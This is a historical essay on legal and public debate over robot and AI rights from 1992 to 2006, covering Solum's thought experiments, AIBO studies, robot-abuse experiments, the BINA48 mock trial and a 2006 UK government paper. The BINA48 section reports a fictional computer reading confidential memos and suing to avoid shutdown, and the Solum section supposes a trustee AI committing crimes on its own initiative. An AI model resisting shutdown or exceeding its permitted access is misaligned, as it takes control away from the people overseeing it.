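The most thorough of these writers was Lawrence Solum, a law professor at Loyola Marymount University. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) hoped to get past a deadlock among philosophers over whether machines could think. A court has to reach a decision, so he asked which of the philosophers' arguments would affect it. He took this approach from Stone, who had used a legal question about trees to clarify a moral one.

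Solum's first case concerns trusts, in which a settlor sets up the trust, a trustee manages its property, and a beneficiary receives the income. He started from programs that already traded shares and paid household bills, and imagined them gradually taking over a trustee's work. At first a program does the routine work and a human makes the decisions. Then settlors start to insist that the human follow the program's investment advice, because trusts do worse when people override it, and one person ends up nominally running tens of thousands of trusts. Finally, a settlor who wants to save the human trustee's fee, or fears embezzlement, names the program itself as trustee. American law already let corporations and governments serve as trustees, but people run both.

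One objection is that nobody could hold the program responsible. If it invested carelessly, it would have no money to compensate the beneficiaries. Solum replies that it could carry insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and a court can't jail a program for theft. His answer to this depends on why courts punish. If they punish to deter, a program incapable of stealing needs no deterring, and settlors ought to prefer it. If they punish to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to educate the public, it is hard to see what punishing a program could achieve. He admits that this is a deep problem, and notes a similar one with corporations, which courts convict of crimes although it is unclear whether they can deserve punishment.

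A trustee also needs judgment. In a textbook example, a settlor tells the trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and then a revolution makes them worthless. A program might keep buying them at bargain prices. The settlor could plan for some surprises, or arrange for a human to take over when the program gets stuck, but this doesn't help if the program fails to detect that anything important has changed. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem, and Solum does not guess whether they will solve it. The program would also need a sense of fairness, for instance when one beneficiary urgently needs money that would otherwise go to another later. If someone sued the trust, the program would have to decide whether to settle and notice when its own lawyers were wasting the trust's money. Solum points out that human trustees often do these things badly too.

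A very simple trust might never raise such problems, but the law had no separate category of trustee for simple trusts. A program would therefore need all these abilities before it could legally manage even the plainest trust, unless lawmakers created a limited kind of trustee with a human in reserve. Solum rejects the objection that the human in reserve would be the real trustee. He compares the program to a friend who looks after a trust for the settlor's children, on the understanding that somebody else will step in if there is a lawsuit. If no lawsuit ever comes, nobody would say that this unnamed substitute had been the trustee all along.

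Solum's replies about punishment and judgment don't fit together well, because the more judgment a program has, the less he can count on its being unable to steal. The program that cannot steal is a simple one that does what its designers intended, but a program that can cope with a revolution has to think of new things to do, some of which may be illegal. He concedes in a footnote that an intelligent enough system might commit a crime on its own initiative, and suggests that a trustee program could pick up inside information from other programs.

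None of this depends on whether the program has an inner life. In Searle's Chinese room, a man answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, without understanding them. Solum thinks this lack of understanding would make no practical difference in a trustee, as long as the investments are sound and the cheques arrive.

### Could a machine claim its freedom?

In Solum's second case, set much further in the future, an AI asks a court to free it. Its lawyer sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. Solum noted that anyone could already write a program that printed a demand for emancipation, so the demand by itself proves nothing. He wanted to know whether the AI should have rights for its own sake, that is, whether it is a moral patient, so he set aside rights that would serve people, such as free speech for machines that produce useful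 information.

The owner might reply that only humans have constitutional rights. Corporations have some, but Solum thinks this gives the AI little support, because a corporation's rights may merely stand in for those of its shareholders. He has a stronger answer to the claim that "person" just means "human". People have never met any other kind of person, and their idea of a person might change if they spent their lives among intelligent machines. He doesn't know how to answer someone who says that humans should put their own kind first, whatever the machine is like. He has a strong intuition that this resembles the arguments of slave owners, but he accepts that his intuition doesn't refute it.

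He also considers the fear that free machines would take over, as in *Terminator 2* (1991). He says that if the danger is real, people should not build such machines. This advice is sensible, but it would not help a judge once such a machine exists.

Most of the owner's remaining arguments have the same form. They hold that every person has some quality, and that a machine can only imitate it. Solum takes six such qualities in turn:

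- A soul. Citizens disagree about religion, so a court should not base its decision on a religious premise that many of them reject.
- Consciousness. Brains are the only things known to have produced it, which creates a presumption against the machine. But nobody can look inside a neighbour's mind either, and if consciousness comes from processes that a computer can reproduce, transistors might do as well as neurons.
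- Intentionality, which is the way thoughts are about things. A thermostat acts as if it knows that the room is cold, and nobody believes that it does. People whose cars drove themselves, however, would soon say that the car knew the short cuts, and he doubts that a jury of such people would be impressed by the Chinese room.
- Feelings. They may depend on hormones that computers lack, and science had not settled this. He also doubts that a person must have emotions, because Spock in *Star Trek* would still deserve to be treated as one without them.
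- Interests. Citizens disagree about what makes a life good, and an AI might find its own good in knowledge, play and friendship.
- Free will. Human choices have causes too, and what makes a choice free is that it results from deliberation. An owner might fit an AI with a button that forced it to obey, but if someone invented such a device for human brains, nobody would conclude that all humans lacked free will.

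The owner's lawyer could still argue that a simulated earthquake shakes nothing. Solum replies that nobody can surf on a simulated wave, but an AI could do a trustee's actual work. This is a good argument that an AI could be competent, but a poor one that it could feel, because doing real work is no evidence of real pain. Solum concedes that if science explained how brains produce consciousness, and it turned out that engineers had given an AI only the outward symptoms, the court should probably reject the AI's claim, however convincing the AI seemed.

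Finally, the owner might claim the AI because he made it. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people own what they produce by their labour. Parents would then seem to own their children, but Locke avoided this conclusion by saying that God, not the parents, gives a child life. Solum sees no need to appeal to God, since even people who believe that parents literally make their children don't think that parents own them, and a human whom scientists built from raw chemicals would not be a slave either. Whether someone can own the AI therefore depends on whether it is a person, so a claim of ownership can't settle whether it is one. Solum mentions the commercial argument that nobody will pay to develop AIs that they cannot own, and suggests that people may have a duty not to bring persons into the world as slaves.

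Solum printed passages from three novels between the parts of his essay. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a computer becomes conscious after engineers keep adding hardware to it, and in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, Hal pleads with the astronaut who is disconnecting him. Solum uses both to answer readers who find it inconceivable that a machine could feel. Readers who can follow these stories can conceive of a feeling machine, though that doesn't make one possible. The passage from William Gibson's *Neuromancer* raises a better legal puzzle, because its AI is a Swiss citizen while a company owns its software and the computer it runs on. Solum himself makes a similar point, that even a slave could have some constitutional rights, so citizenship without freedom is less absurd than it sounds.

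He does not say who should win the case. He expects the answer to come from people's everyday experience with AIs and from good theories of how the mind works, and in 1992 there was little of either. The theories would have to do most of the work, since a manufacturer can design a machine to seem like a person, as David's makers did in *A.I.*

### Papers that seldom cited one another

Harris found that Solum's many footnotes cited none of the earlier legal papers on robots. Harris suggests this is unsurprising, because the earlier writers held no posts in legal academia and did not publish in mainstream law reviews. A law professor searching the usual legal sources in 1992 would have been unlikely to find articles in *Student Lawyer* or in *Futures*, the journal that had published articles by both Lehman-Wilzig and the Hawaii planners.

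Other scholars missed these articles too. Lehman-Wilzig's collected seven citations in the 26 years before 2007. Willick's gained few, most of them from 2018 or later, and the earliest citation of Freitas that Harris found dates from 2004. David Gunkel, who wrote a book on robot rights, suggested several reasons why Freitas's piece was neglected, including that it had gone by three different titles and had come too early. Citations reflect only readers who write papers, so law students may have enjoyed Freitas's piece in 1985 without citing it.

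These early works did get some attention. Freitas mentioned Putnam, and McNally and Inayatullah called Lehman-Wilzig's work a "landmark article". Solum's essay had far more citations than the rest, with 628 when Harris checked, compared with 82 for the Hawaii planners and 78 for Lehman-Wilzig. A later law review article, *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, opens with Solum's two thought experiments. But more than half of the essay's citations came between 2018 and 2021, and many of the early ones concerned copyright and liability rather than what anyone might owe to a machine.

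In 1994 Curtis Karnow, a practising lawyer, proposed "electronic personalities" as a new kind of legal entity, partly to shield people from liability. He did not cite Solum or Stone. The European Parliament used almost the same term in 2017.

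## Robots, activists and a mock trial, 1999 to 2005

Until the late 1990s, almost everyone who wrote about robot rights was writing about machines that readers could not encounter in person. In 1999 Sony began selling a robot dog called AIBO, and within a few years people could watch a humanoid robot on television and buy a small robot to clean their floors. Over the same period, a humorous website, an essay in *Time* and a mock trial brought the question of robot rights to people who did not read law reviews.

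### What the new robots could do

AIBO could find a ball and kick it, and its behaviour changed depending on how its owner treated it. By 2002 it cost about $1,000 (University of Washington, *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons*). Honda introduced ASIMO, a humanoid that could walk and climb stairs, in 2000, and in 2002 the robot rang the opening bell at the New York Stock Exchange. Honda did not sell it, so most people saw it only at demonstrations or on a screen. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with no face, went on sale in 2002.

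*Killing a Robot* (Bartneck, 2006) reports that Robosapien, a toy humanoid, had sold about 1.5 million units by January 2005. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) gives the same figure for AIBO, apparently because Bartneck and Hu reversed the order of a list of robots but kept the words "the latter".

Kismet, a mechanical head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, came closest to seeming like a person. It had oversized eyes, movable eyebrows and red lips made of surgical tape. Babies learn because adults treat them as social creatures, and Breazeal wanted adults to treat Kismet the same way. Soskis (2004) wrote in *Man and the Machines* that Kismet recognised faces, took turns in conversation and looked around the room when people had ignored it for a while. It spoke only in babble but could respond to the pitch of a voice.

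A researcher who had failed to get Kismet's attention once sighed that it didn't like her. Kismet turned, looked into her eyes and cooed. Soskis wrote that it was trying to comfort her, but an observer would have seen the same thing if the program had only classified her tone of voice and produced the matching response.

Rodney Brooks directed the laboratory where Breazeal built Kismet. In *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?* (2000), he wrote that the robots of the time could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board, were clumsier than a one-year-old, and did not recognise that they were the same robots they had been the day before.

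### What AIBO's owners wrote

Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman studied how people who lived with a robot thought about it. They collected 6,438 messages from online discussion forums about AIBO and published their analysis as *Hardware companions?* (2003). The messages came from three forums, according to the University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002).

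The team coded the messages by the ideas members expressed about AIBO. A member could express several, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. Three quarters treated AIBO as technology, 60% wrote about its mental states, 59% about a social rapport with it and 49% about its lifelike qualities. Few attributed moral standing to it, and the figure usually quoted is 12%. The messages came from 182 owners, according to *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009), so 12% would be about 22 people.

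The researchers counted three beliefs under moral standing: that AIBO deserved respect, that it had rights, and that people could hold it responsible for its actions. This share is therefore not limited to people who thought AIBO had rights. The first two beliefs treat the robot as a moral patient, and the third as a moral agent. The researchers could therefore have counted an owner who sincerely blamed AIBO for breaking a vase together with one who thought it wrong to switch AIBO off.

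The figure may also be too low, because the researchers read members' posts without questioning them. This avoided suggesting ideas to members, but it would miss anyone who believed AIBO had rights and never wrote about them. On the other hand, people who join a forum about a robot dog are presumably fonder of it than most, which could make the figure too high. A shorter paper by Kahn, Friedman and Hagman sorted the other ideas differently, under essences, agency and social standing, and also reported that members seldom attributed moral standing to AIBO.

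On a view like Ryder's, owners who really believed AIBO could suffer should have thought they owed it something. Some mental states, such as wanting a ball, involve no suffering, which could account for some of the gap between 60% and 12%. But the simplest explanation is that many owners talked about AIBO's moods the way drivers say a car doesn't want to start. Bartneck and Hu point out that people switch AIBO off when it bores them, which nobody would accept doing to a dog.

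The result reached newspaper readers in February 2004, when The Christian Science Monitor published *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* Kahn's concern was for children. He and his colleagues had watched 80 preschoolers spend 40 minutes each with AIBO, and he thought a pet with no needs could not teach a child that other people's wishes sometimes come first. This is a reason to give a child a real dog, even if nobody can wrong a robot.

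### Electric shocks for a robot

People's behaviour may not match what they write on a forum. Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) tested behaviour directly in *Robot Abuse* by repeating Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. Milgram had told volunteers to teach word pairs to a student and to give him a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The student was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in increasing pain and begged them to stop. In the version Bartneck's team copied, 40% of the volunteers continued to the highest setting, 450 volts.

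The team wanted to test the "Media Equation", the theory that people apply the rules of social life to computers. If the theory held completely for robots, people should be as reluctant to hurt a robot as they are to hurt a person. At the Technical University of Eindhoven, 20 students and employees each sat facing a robot that could make facial expressions and shake its arms. The experimenter told them the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. The participants had to give it electric shocks, adding 15 volts after each one. As the voltage rose, the robot shook harder, and a synthetic voice complained that the shocks hurt and asked them to stop. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

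All 20 participants went to 450 volts, compared with an average of 315 for Milgram's volunteers. The team concluded that people are less concerned about abusing robots than about abusing other people.

That is probably true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. It compared people in Eindhoven in 2005 with Americans whom Milgram had tested decades earlier, and it had no comparison group that gave shocks to a human. Bartneck and Hu also concede that participants might have given stronger shocks if the scale had gone higher. They mention a closer comparison, by Mel Slater and colleagues, in which 17 of 20 participants gave the maximum shock to a virtual character they knew was not real. With so few participants, 17 and 20 are hard to tell apart, so people may have treated the pleading robot much as they would a virtual character.

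The Eindhoven participants showed compassion for the robot but still gave it the next shock. Pity is a poor guide to demand for robot rights if people act against it whenever someone in charge tells them to continue.

Soskis tells a story from Chris Malcolm of the University of Edinburgh about a physicist who challenges a robot designer to build an indestructible robot. The designer puts a small furry machine on the table and hands the physicist a hammer. When the physicist raises the hammer, the machine rolls onto its back, squeals and looks up at him with enormous, frightened eyes. He takes pity on it and puts the hammer down.

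Malcolm's story is imaginary, but Bartneck and Hu ran an experiment with real robots. Each student spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a flashlight. The experimenter then said the robot had not become intelligent enough and told the student to kill it with a hammer, so that it could not pass its genes on to later robots. By the end, the students had destroyed all the robots the researchers had bought. These robots had no fur and did not squeal, so the experiment doesn't refute Malcolm. His robot survives because its designer knew what would move a physicist, whether or not the physicist had any opinion about robots in general.

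### How serious was the Society?

Scriven had imagined societies for the prevention of cruelty to robots in 1960. In 1999 Pete Remine founded one in Seattle, the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots. On its website, the society told readers who asked whether it was serious that it was "exactly as serious as robots are sentient". It noted that people had also ridiculed the animal society whose name it had adapted.

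The Next Web's *Meet the nonprofit that's already fighting for the rights of sentient robots* (2019) described the Society as an organisation that had been fighting for robots for twenty years. Its founder, Remine, was more modest in Quartz's *There's an organization devoted to fighting for robot rights*, saying he had "just made a humorous website" about an idea that might become relevant some day. Quartz noted that the Society explained why robots deserved rights but did no other advocacy. Remine's account is the more reliable one, so the Society is poor evidence of a robot rights movement in 1999.

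Remine did take the underlying idea seriously. In *The plan to protect robots from human cruelty*, he dismissed worries about kicking robot dogs as "fake" issues and said he wanted a solid ethical foundation. He told KALW's *When A Robot Comes Knocking On The Door* (2012) that the time to get serious would come when a robot knocked on his door and asked for help. That condition would be easy to fake, because an engineer could build a robot to knock on doors and ask for help long before anyone could build one that needed it.

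### Kurzweil, the transhumanists and Brooks

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of software that recognises print and speech, argued in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that computers would overtake the human brain within a few decades. Soskis quotes his forecast that machines will then claim to be human, "And we'll believe them." The forecast is about what people will believe, so it could come true even if the machines felt nothing.

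In 1998, advocates of using technology to extend human abilities drew up the Transhumanist Declaration, which supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial minds. People could sign it without believing that such minds would exist.

Brooks addressed a general audience in his essay, parts of which first appeared in *Time*'s 3 July 2000 issue. A version ran on 18 October in *MIT Tech Talk*, the university's newspaper. He began with the animated paper clip that offered advice to Microsoft Word users. If it typed that it wanted to vote for president, he wrote, people would click it out of existence without a second thought. He then asked what it would take for them to listen.

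His answer had two conditions. People would have to feel that robots were their emotional equals, and the robots would have to really want the rights. He was pessimistic about the first because humans had a poor record of granting equality even to one another. On the second, he argued that humans are machines made of organic molecules and they want things, so it must be possible in principle to build other machines that want things too.

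This is a good argument against anyone who accepts that people are machines but thinks that no machine could ever feel. It doesn't show that a computer could feel. Brooks added that large enough computers could model the interactions of those molecules, but a critic could reply that a simulated feeling, like Solum's simulated earthquake, is not the real thing. Brooks dismissed his opponents rather quickly, comparing their belief in a soul or in undiscovered physics to belief in an elixir of life.

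He ended by arguing that people would want their household robots to be as free of ethical problems as a refrigerator, which nobody feels guilty about running all day and night. He therefore expected several "species" of robot, some of them appliances and others that people would feel more and more empathy for. Only the second kind would one day ask for better treatment. Many later writers missed this distinction. Brooks worked on both kinds. He co-founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba two years later, and Bartneck and Hu report his remark that he would nearly have achieved his goal when his graduate students felt guilty about turning a robot off.

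### A computer asks for an injunction

In a mock trial at an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco on 16 September 2003, an imaginary computer called BINA48 asked the court to stop its owner from disconnecting it. The trial's premise was that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2020, according to a report the following week in the Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors.

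In the scenario, the Exabit Corporation had built BINA48 to answer customers' telephone calls in place of human operators. BINA48 read confidential memos and learned that the company planned to shut it down and use its parts in a new model, so it emailed several lawyers. *Plaintiff's Brief* (Rothblatt, 2006) reprints the message, in which BINA48 writes that it loves every day it lives and can pay its own legal fees. It had saved more than $10,000 by moonlighting as an online researcher.

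Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and satellite entrepreneur, represented BINA48. She asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until a court can hear the full case. Her petition made three alternative claims: battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and cruelty to animals. She also cited California's laws on the care of patients on life support. She argued that the harm was imminent and that money could not make up for the loss of a life. She also argued that a delay would do Exabit little harm, because BINA48 was still doing its job.

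The claims would have had very different consequences. Battery is a wrong against a person, so winning on that claim would have made BINA48 something close to a person. Laws against cruelty protect animals that are still property, and they generally allow an owner to have a vet painlessly put down a healthy pet. If the judge had treated BINA48 as an animal, Exabit might still have been allowed to switch it off, as long as it did so humanely.

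Marc Bernstein, representing the company, accepted that a conscious computer might deserve some legal protection. But he argued that Rothblatt had shown only that BINA48 could simulate consciousness, perhaps better than many telephone operators could, so it was still property. He asked whether people would also have to become the guardians of intelligent microwave ovens and toasters.

Bernstein had the stronger argument. Exabit had trained BINA48 to empathise with callers and to pass for human, so its moving email, like David's love in *A.I.*, was weak evidence of feeling. But the audience, which served as the jury, also saw a human face, as it would have in a film. Rothblatt had an actress play a hologram of BINA48, and Soskis describes her sitting beside her lawyer and silently showing disappointment, resolve and terror during the argument. The jury sided overwhelmingly with the computer.

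Joseph McMenamin, the acting judge, overruled them. Soskis says that he recommended leaving the issue to an imaginary legislature. According to the Law Gazette, he refused the injunction but barred the company from turning BINA48 off before an appeal. Both accounts seem to be right. In the ruling, as quoted in Natale (2007), McMenamin did not think that the legislature had given a computer standing to sue, and he doubted that a court could do so on its own. Rothblatt confirms that McMenamin suspended his order pending an appeal to a higher court.

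Like Louvois in the hearing over Data, McMenamin protected the machine without finding that it was conscious, though only for the length of an appeal. Indefinitely protecting any machine that asked for it would have imposed a much greater burden.

Rothblatt continued the story at a second mock hearing, in Florida in December 2005. In her brief, BINA48 has lost all its appeals in California, moved itself to another of the company's computers in Florida and increased its savings to $88,000. She listed these fictional events under "Procedural History", as a lawyer would list real ones. For the Florida hearing she added a claim under the Thirteenth Amendment, which Solum had also used for his imaginary AI.

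News of the first hearing spread well beyond the lawyers in the room. A user called tuba_dude described it in *AI Sues for Its Life in Mock Trial*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot that drew 823 comments. A DQ Week columnist wrote in *Preparing for an intelligent future* that real courts would inevitably face such cases if Kurzweil and others were right about when computers would become self-aware.

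### The question in a magazine for lawyers

Soskis opened his article with the mock trial. The article ran in the first 2005 issue of *Legal Affairs*, an American law magazine, and reached readers by December 2004. The line under the headline said it was time to think about how to grant legal rights to computers. Soskis is more cautious in the article itself, writing near the end that no such rights are imminent.

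Soskis therefore had to explain why anyone should care yet. His best reason was liability. When several programmers have written parts of a system and it injures someone, it can be hard to say who is to blame. Wendell Wallach, who was writing a book on robot morality, told him that companies might encourage people to think of computers as autonomous to escape liability themselves. If so, manufacturers could be the first to push seriously for legal personhood, and injured people would have good reason to oppose it. Soskis also thought that working out why a machine should not have rights would teach people what they value in themselves, and might let them discuss the legal status of the unborn or the brain-dead more calmly.

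Soskis then asked how a court might decide. Some scholars had proposed a version of Turing's test in which the judge questioned the machine only about ethics. A machine that passed could count as a moral agent. But Searle's objection to the original test applies to this one too, and a machine could discuss ethics well without having any welfare to protect. Brooks had written that scientists did not yet know what would convince people that a robot was conscious. Following Solum, Soskis concluded that people's everyday experience of living with machines would probably matter more than any performance in court.

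For that reason he expected the first candidate for rights to be a descendant of Kismet rather than a computer like BINA48. Breazeal and a Hollywood effects studio had since built Leonardo, a furry robot with 32 motors in its face. She found that people reacted more strongly to the robot than to an on-screen animation of it. Soskis inferred that a decision about such a robot would depend as much on what it evoked in people as on what it was.

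This seems right as a prediction, but it is a worrying way to decide which robots get rights, because it would favour those whose makers had spent money on their faces. A machine that could suffer but looked like a filing cabinet would get no rights. Soskis found it reassuring that people control the design of robots and would create one worthy of rights only if they chose to. But a toy company gives a robot large eyes to sell toys, and may do so without anyone there making a decision about rights.

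He also described some weaker protections that Christopher Stone had suggested under the name "legal considerateness". A state could protect an advanced machine as it protects historic buildings, or for its scientific value, as American law protects endangered species. It could also forbid cruelty to robots because people who mistreat them might learn to mistreat one another. None of these would be a robot right in the strict sense, because each protects the machine for the sake of people.

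Stone told Soskis that lawyers had mostly ignored the subject because the law has rarely granted rights in the abstract, and courts take up such questions when somebody brings them a case. In 2004, when roboticists were holding their first meetings on ethics at Sanremo and Fukuoka, no machine yet had a case that a judge would have to hear. A Slashdot user, nicholast, recommended Soskis's article in a post titled *Legal Rights for Computers*, which drew 550 comments. One of the top-rated replies joked that a court had already settled the matter in Maddox v. Data, a fictional case from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*.

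## The British government paper of 2006 and its press coverage

The British government released *Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?* on 20 December 2006, along with more than two hundred other short papers on the next fifty years. It was a little over 700 words long. Within days, newspapers, broadcasters and bloggers on both sides of the Atlantic had reported it, usually in more confident terms than the paper's own. Four months later, a group of British roboticists publicly attacked the paper.

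### A consultancy, a polling company and 246 papers

The Horizon Scanning Centre, a unit of the government's Office of Science and Innovation, had commissioned the papers in two sets, the Delta Scan and the Sigma Scan. The Institute for the Future, an American research organisation, compiled the Delta Scan, which had 100 papers according to Science|Business. Experientia's *UK foresight studies identify emerging trends over the next 50 years* counts another 146 in the Sigma Scan, which makes 246 in total, but The Register, following the Financial Times, gave the total as 270.

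King had explained the difference between the two scans at the May 2006 meeting. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary, the Delta Scan covered scientific and technical possibilities, and the Sigma Scan covered society's assumptions and reactions. The robot paper was part of the Sigma Scan, so it was mainly about how people might respond to intelligent machines rather than when engineers would build them.

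Outsights, a small London management consultancy, wrote the paper with the polling company Ipsos MORI. According to Ipsos MORI's *Horizons*, the work was commissioned in March 2005, and the company later adapted the method for other sectors. *Foresight and Horizon Scanning*, a 2006 blog post, reproduces the Sigma Scan website's description, which promised a "quality assured synthesis" of some of the world's best horizon scanning. The sources included think tanks, academic publications, newspapers, charities, blogs and futurists. That mixture suited a paper about public reactions, since someone who wants to campaign for robots is more likely to write a blog than an article in an engineering journal, but it was a poorer basis for estimating when machines would become intelligent.

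### What the paper contained

A reader can piece together much of the paper's argument from the people who quoted it. If "artificial intelligence is achieved and widely deployed", or if robots become able to copy and upgrade themselves, "calls may be made" for robots to have human rights. Duties such as voting and paying taxes might balance these rights. InformationWeek quotes the paper on both points. Pountain (2012), in a column written in May 2007, quotes a warning that the new rights "may clash with owner's property rights". Finally, if robots won full rights, states "will be obligated" to give them the same benefits as citizens, such as housing, income support and "robo-healthcare" (repairs).

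The paper's wording becomes more certain as the events it describes become more remote. Calls for robot rights "may" come, but if robots are given "full rights", states "will" have to provide them with benefits. Journalists liked this last claim best, and The Register, techpartner.news, The Times and the American news agency AP all quoted it. It is legally doubtful, because legal rights don't always include a right to benefits. A company has legal rights, but no state owes it a house. Some foreigners living in Britain can own property and sue in court but can't claim housing benefit. The claim is true only if "full rights" includes benefits by definition, which makes it a tautology.

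The clause about property got less attention, though a minister would have found it more useful. Freeing a robot takes valuable property from its owner, who would want compensation. Britain paid slave owners £20 million when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s.

Elsewhere the consultants wrote that people might ask for certain rights for robots simply because robots had become more important and more sophisticated, and that widely usable artificial intelligence would then intensify the debate. This condition is much easier to meet, because fond owners could start asking before anyone built an intelligent machine. The consultants also mentioned that some people thought such intelligence likely in the coming years, which doesn't fit well with a timescale that begins at 21 years.

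Winfield was unsure who would be calling for robot rights, but in at least one passage the robots do so themselves. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch editorial *Rights for robots* quotes a sentence in which robots petition high courts around the world for "ever-increasing rights" until they have full legal rights. A court would first have to accept that a machine can sue, and BINA48's case in San Francisco had failed on that point.

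Winfield noted that the paper's only link was to the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots. The society was Pete Remine's humorous website, so it was poor support for the paper's central claim. The consultants may have chosen it because its name made it look like evidence that calls for robot rights had already begun.

The St. Louis editorial also includes a passage from the government paper about the "hydrot", a machine controlled by rat neurons in a dish fitted with electrodes. Either the consultants or the newspaper had misspelt "hybrot", short for hybrid robot. It was the government paper's most interesting example, because a machine with living nerve cells comes closer than a computer to having whatever makes animals feel pain. The newspaper used it to joke about rat-brained office computers filing lawsuits.

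The consultants also wrote that advanced robots could encourage some thinkers to regard "the human brain as nothing more than a special type of computer". In 1988 the two planners in Hawaii's court system had listed, among the effects of robotics, belief systems that view "the human brain as only a special type of computer". The wording is so close that the consultants had probably read the planners' article, or something that borrowed from it. If so, some of the early work that law professors overlooked reached a government.

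### Did the paper give a likelihood?

Winfield reported that the paper gave the development one star out of three for likelihood. But AP, apparently describing the same page, reported that the paper "did not address the likelihood" that anyone would develop a robot that sought rights.

The AP reporter had probably seen the ratings, since the same sentence puts the issue at least 20 years away, which matches Winfield's 21 to 50 or more years. The most likely explanation is that AP and Winfield were writing about different events. AP meant the chance that somebody would build such a robot. Winfield's star applied to the calls for human rights, which require both the robot and people, or robots, to make them. It would therefore cover capability and demand together, and nobody could infer the likelihood of capability alone from it. The reporter may also have noticed the dates but missed the star.

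There is little reason to doubt the single star for likelihood that Winfield reported. He linked to the paper and described its length and timescale. He was also making fun of it, and a low rating made its authors look more sensible, so he had no reason to invent one. Readers of the other news reports would not have known about the rating. AP reported that the paper gave no likelihood, and InformationWeek, The Register and techpartner.news did not mention likelihood.

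### From "may" to "will"

The Financial Times had the story on 19 December, a day before the official release, and The Register credited it the next day. The BBC followed on 21 December with "Robots could demand legal rights", a headline that *Robot rights* (2006), a blog post of the same day, repeated. The condition had a different fate in each newsroom:

| Report | Headline or claim | The condition that machines first become intelligent |
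|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | Robots "will have rights" | Missing from the headline |
| BBC | Robots "could demand legal rights" | Missing from the headline, though "could" keeps some doubt |
| AP | Robots might one day be smart enough to demand emancipation | Kept in the opening sentence |
| InformationWeek | Robots "will get" the same rights as humans | Missing from the headline and opening, quoted further down |
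| techpartner.news | Fully sentient robots will be commonplace by 2056 | Turned into a forecast |
| St. Louis Post-Dispatch | The study "sees the day coming" when computers have legal rights | Missing from the claim |

AP covered the paper best. Its reporter called it "speculative" in the first sentence and quoted King's denial that the government was predicting anything. InformationWeek's headline of 23 December contradicted the quotations in the article below it.

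Some reports also gave the paper more authority than it had. techpartner.news attributed its findings to "the scientists", though consultants and pollsters had written it. On CBS, Boyle told Americans that the British government had spent a lot of taxpayers' money on "a special report into the rights of tomorrow's robots". The money had paid for a whole research programme, and the paper made up only two pages of it. He ended with the right to strike, which he had apparently added himself.

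The voting vacuum cleaner was also an addition, from the Financial Times. The St. Louis editorial had one chatting with an intelligent weed-whacker in the queue at the polling station. The paper was about machines with artificial intelligence, but picturing a Roomba with a ballot paper encourages readers to forget that condition and laugh at the conclusion.

The Financial Times also cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws and quoted Henrik Christensen. The Three Laws were an odd choice for a story about rights, since they give robots none. Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" would have suited the subject much better. Christensen's remark that conscious robots probably should have rights gave the story an expert's support for a moral claim, but the consultants' sentence about "calls" did not make that claim.

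The paper's own side helped to blur the difference between machines that understand themselves and machines that are merely useful. Julian Thompson of Ipsos MORI told Beard that machines with a complex understanding of themselves and the world would raise the question of where to "draw the line with citizenship". He added that people needed a serious debate about rights if robots were part of their world and did things for them. Self-understanding is at least a possible reason for giving a machine rights, but doing things for people is not, since ordinary household appliances already do that.

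One commenter on Techdirt's *Who'll Pay For C3PO's Social Security Benefits?* (2006) claimed to own several slave robots and threatened war if he had to free them. Another reader observed that a robot would ask for equal rights only if somebody had programmed it to. This was a better point than most of the journalists made, though it assumes that machines never learn to want anything by themselves. Spijkers, who got the story from the BBC, wrote that a government study had "predicted" that robots could demand human rights within fifty years. A user of an online forum had heard that Britain had just passed a "Robotic Rights Act", but could find no sign of it apart from the horizon scan.

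None of this explains why journalists picked this paper out of 246. AP also mentioned papers on artificial retinas and life-extending drugs, which experts thought were only a decade away. The Register listed energy, demographic change and stem cells among the other subjects. The timing may have played a part, as the papers came out five days before Christmas, and The Register put "Must be Christmas" under its headline. Pountain, writing in May, thought the silly season had come early that year. He put the robot paper beside a defence document that warned of a Marxist revival among the middle classes, and found both funnier than anything on television.

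Pountain then backed his scorn with a serious argument that nothing can have rights unless it has interests of its own to defend, the first being survival. Even a single cell, he said, seeks what is good for it and avoids what is bad. He had seen experimental robots that sensed a low battery and went looking for a socket, but said roboticists mostly ignored such work as frivolous. In his view a robot would need a sense of its own body, then memories coloured by feeling, then some grasp of other minds, before it could use abstract moral rules. This would be a reasonable research programme for building a moral agent, but it is a stricter test than necessary for a moral patient. His own opening definition, taken literally, would already cover the robot looking for a socket.

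### The government's defence

King responded to the headlines by saying that the government was "not in the business of predicting the future" but had to explore a wide range of possibilities. He told AP that the papers were "aimed at stimulating debate and critical discussion" to improve policy. *Robot rights* likened this to Ursula Le Guin's statement that science fiction authors try only to describe what is going on now. The two views are only partly alike, because Le Guin was denying that such stories are about the future at all, while King believed that imagining several futures would help officials prepare for the real one.

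The Register reported that the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, had already used the scans' findings to support its request for money in the next spending review.

People who later worked on such papers described them much as King had. *Update to The Sigma Scan* (Diepeveen, Janta and colleagues, 2011), which revised a quarter of the collection, called the papers short "think-pieces". *Love me love my robot*, a horizon scanning paper on care robots from the bioethics organisation BioCentre, contrasts such papers with "a rigorous and detailed research report" and says that they should provoke people and disrupt their assumptions.

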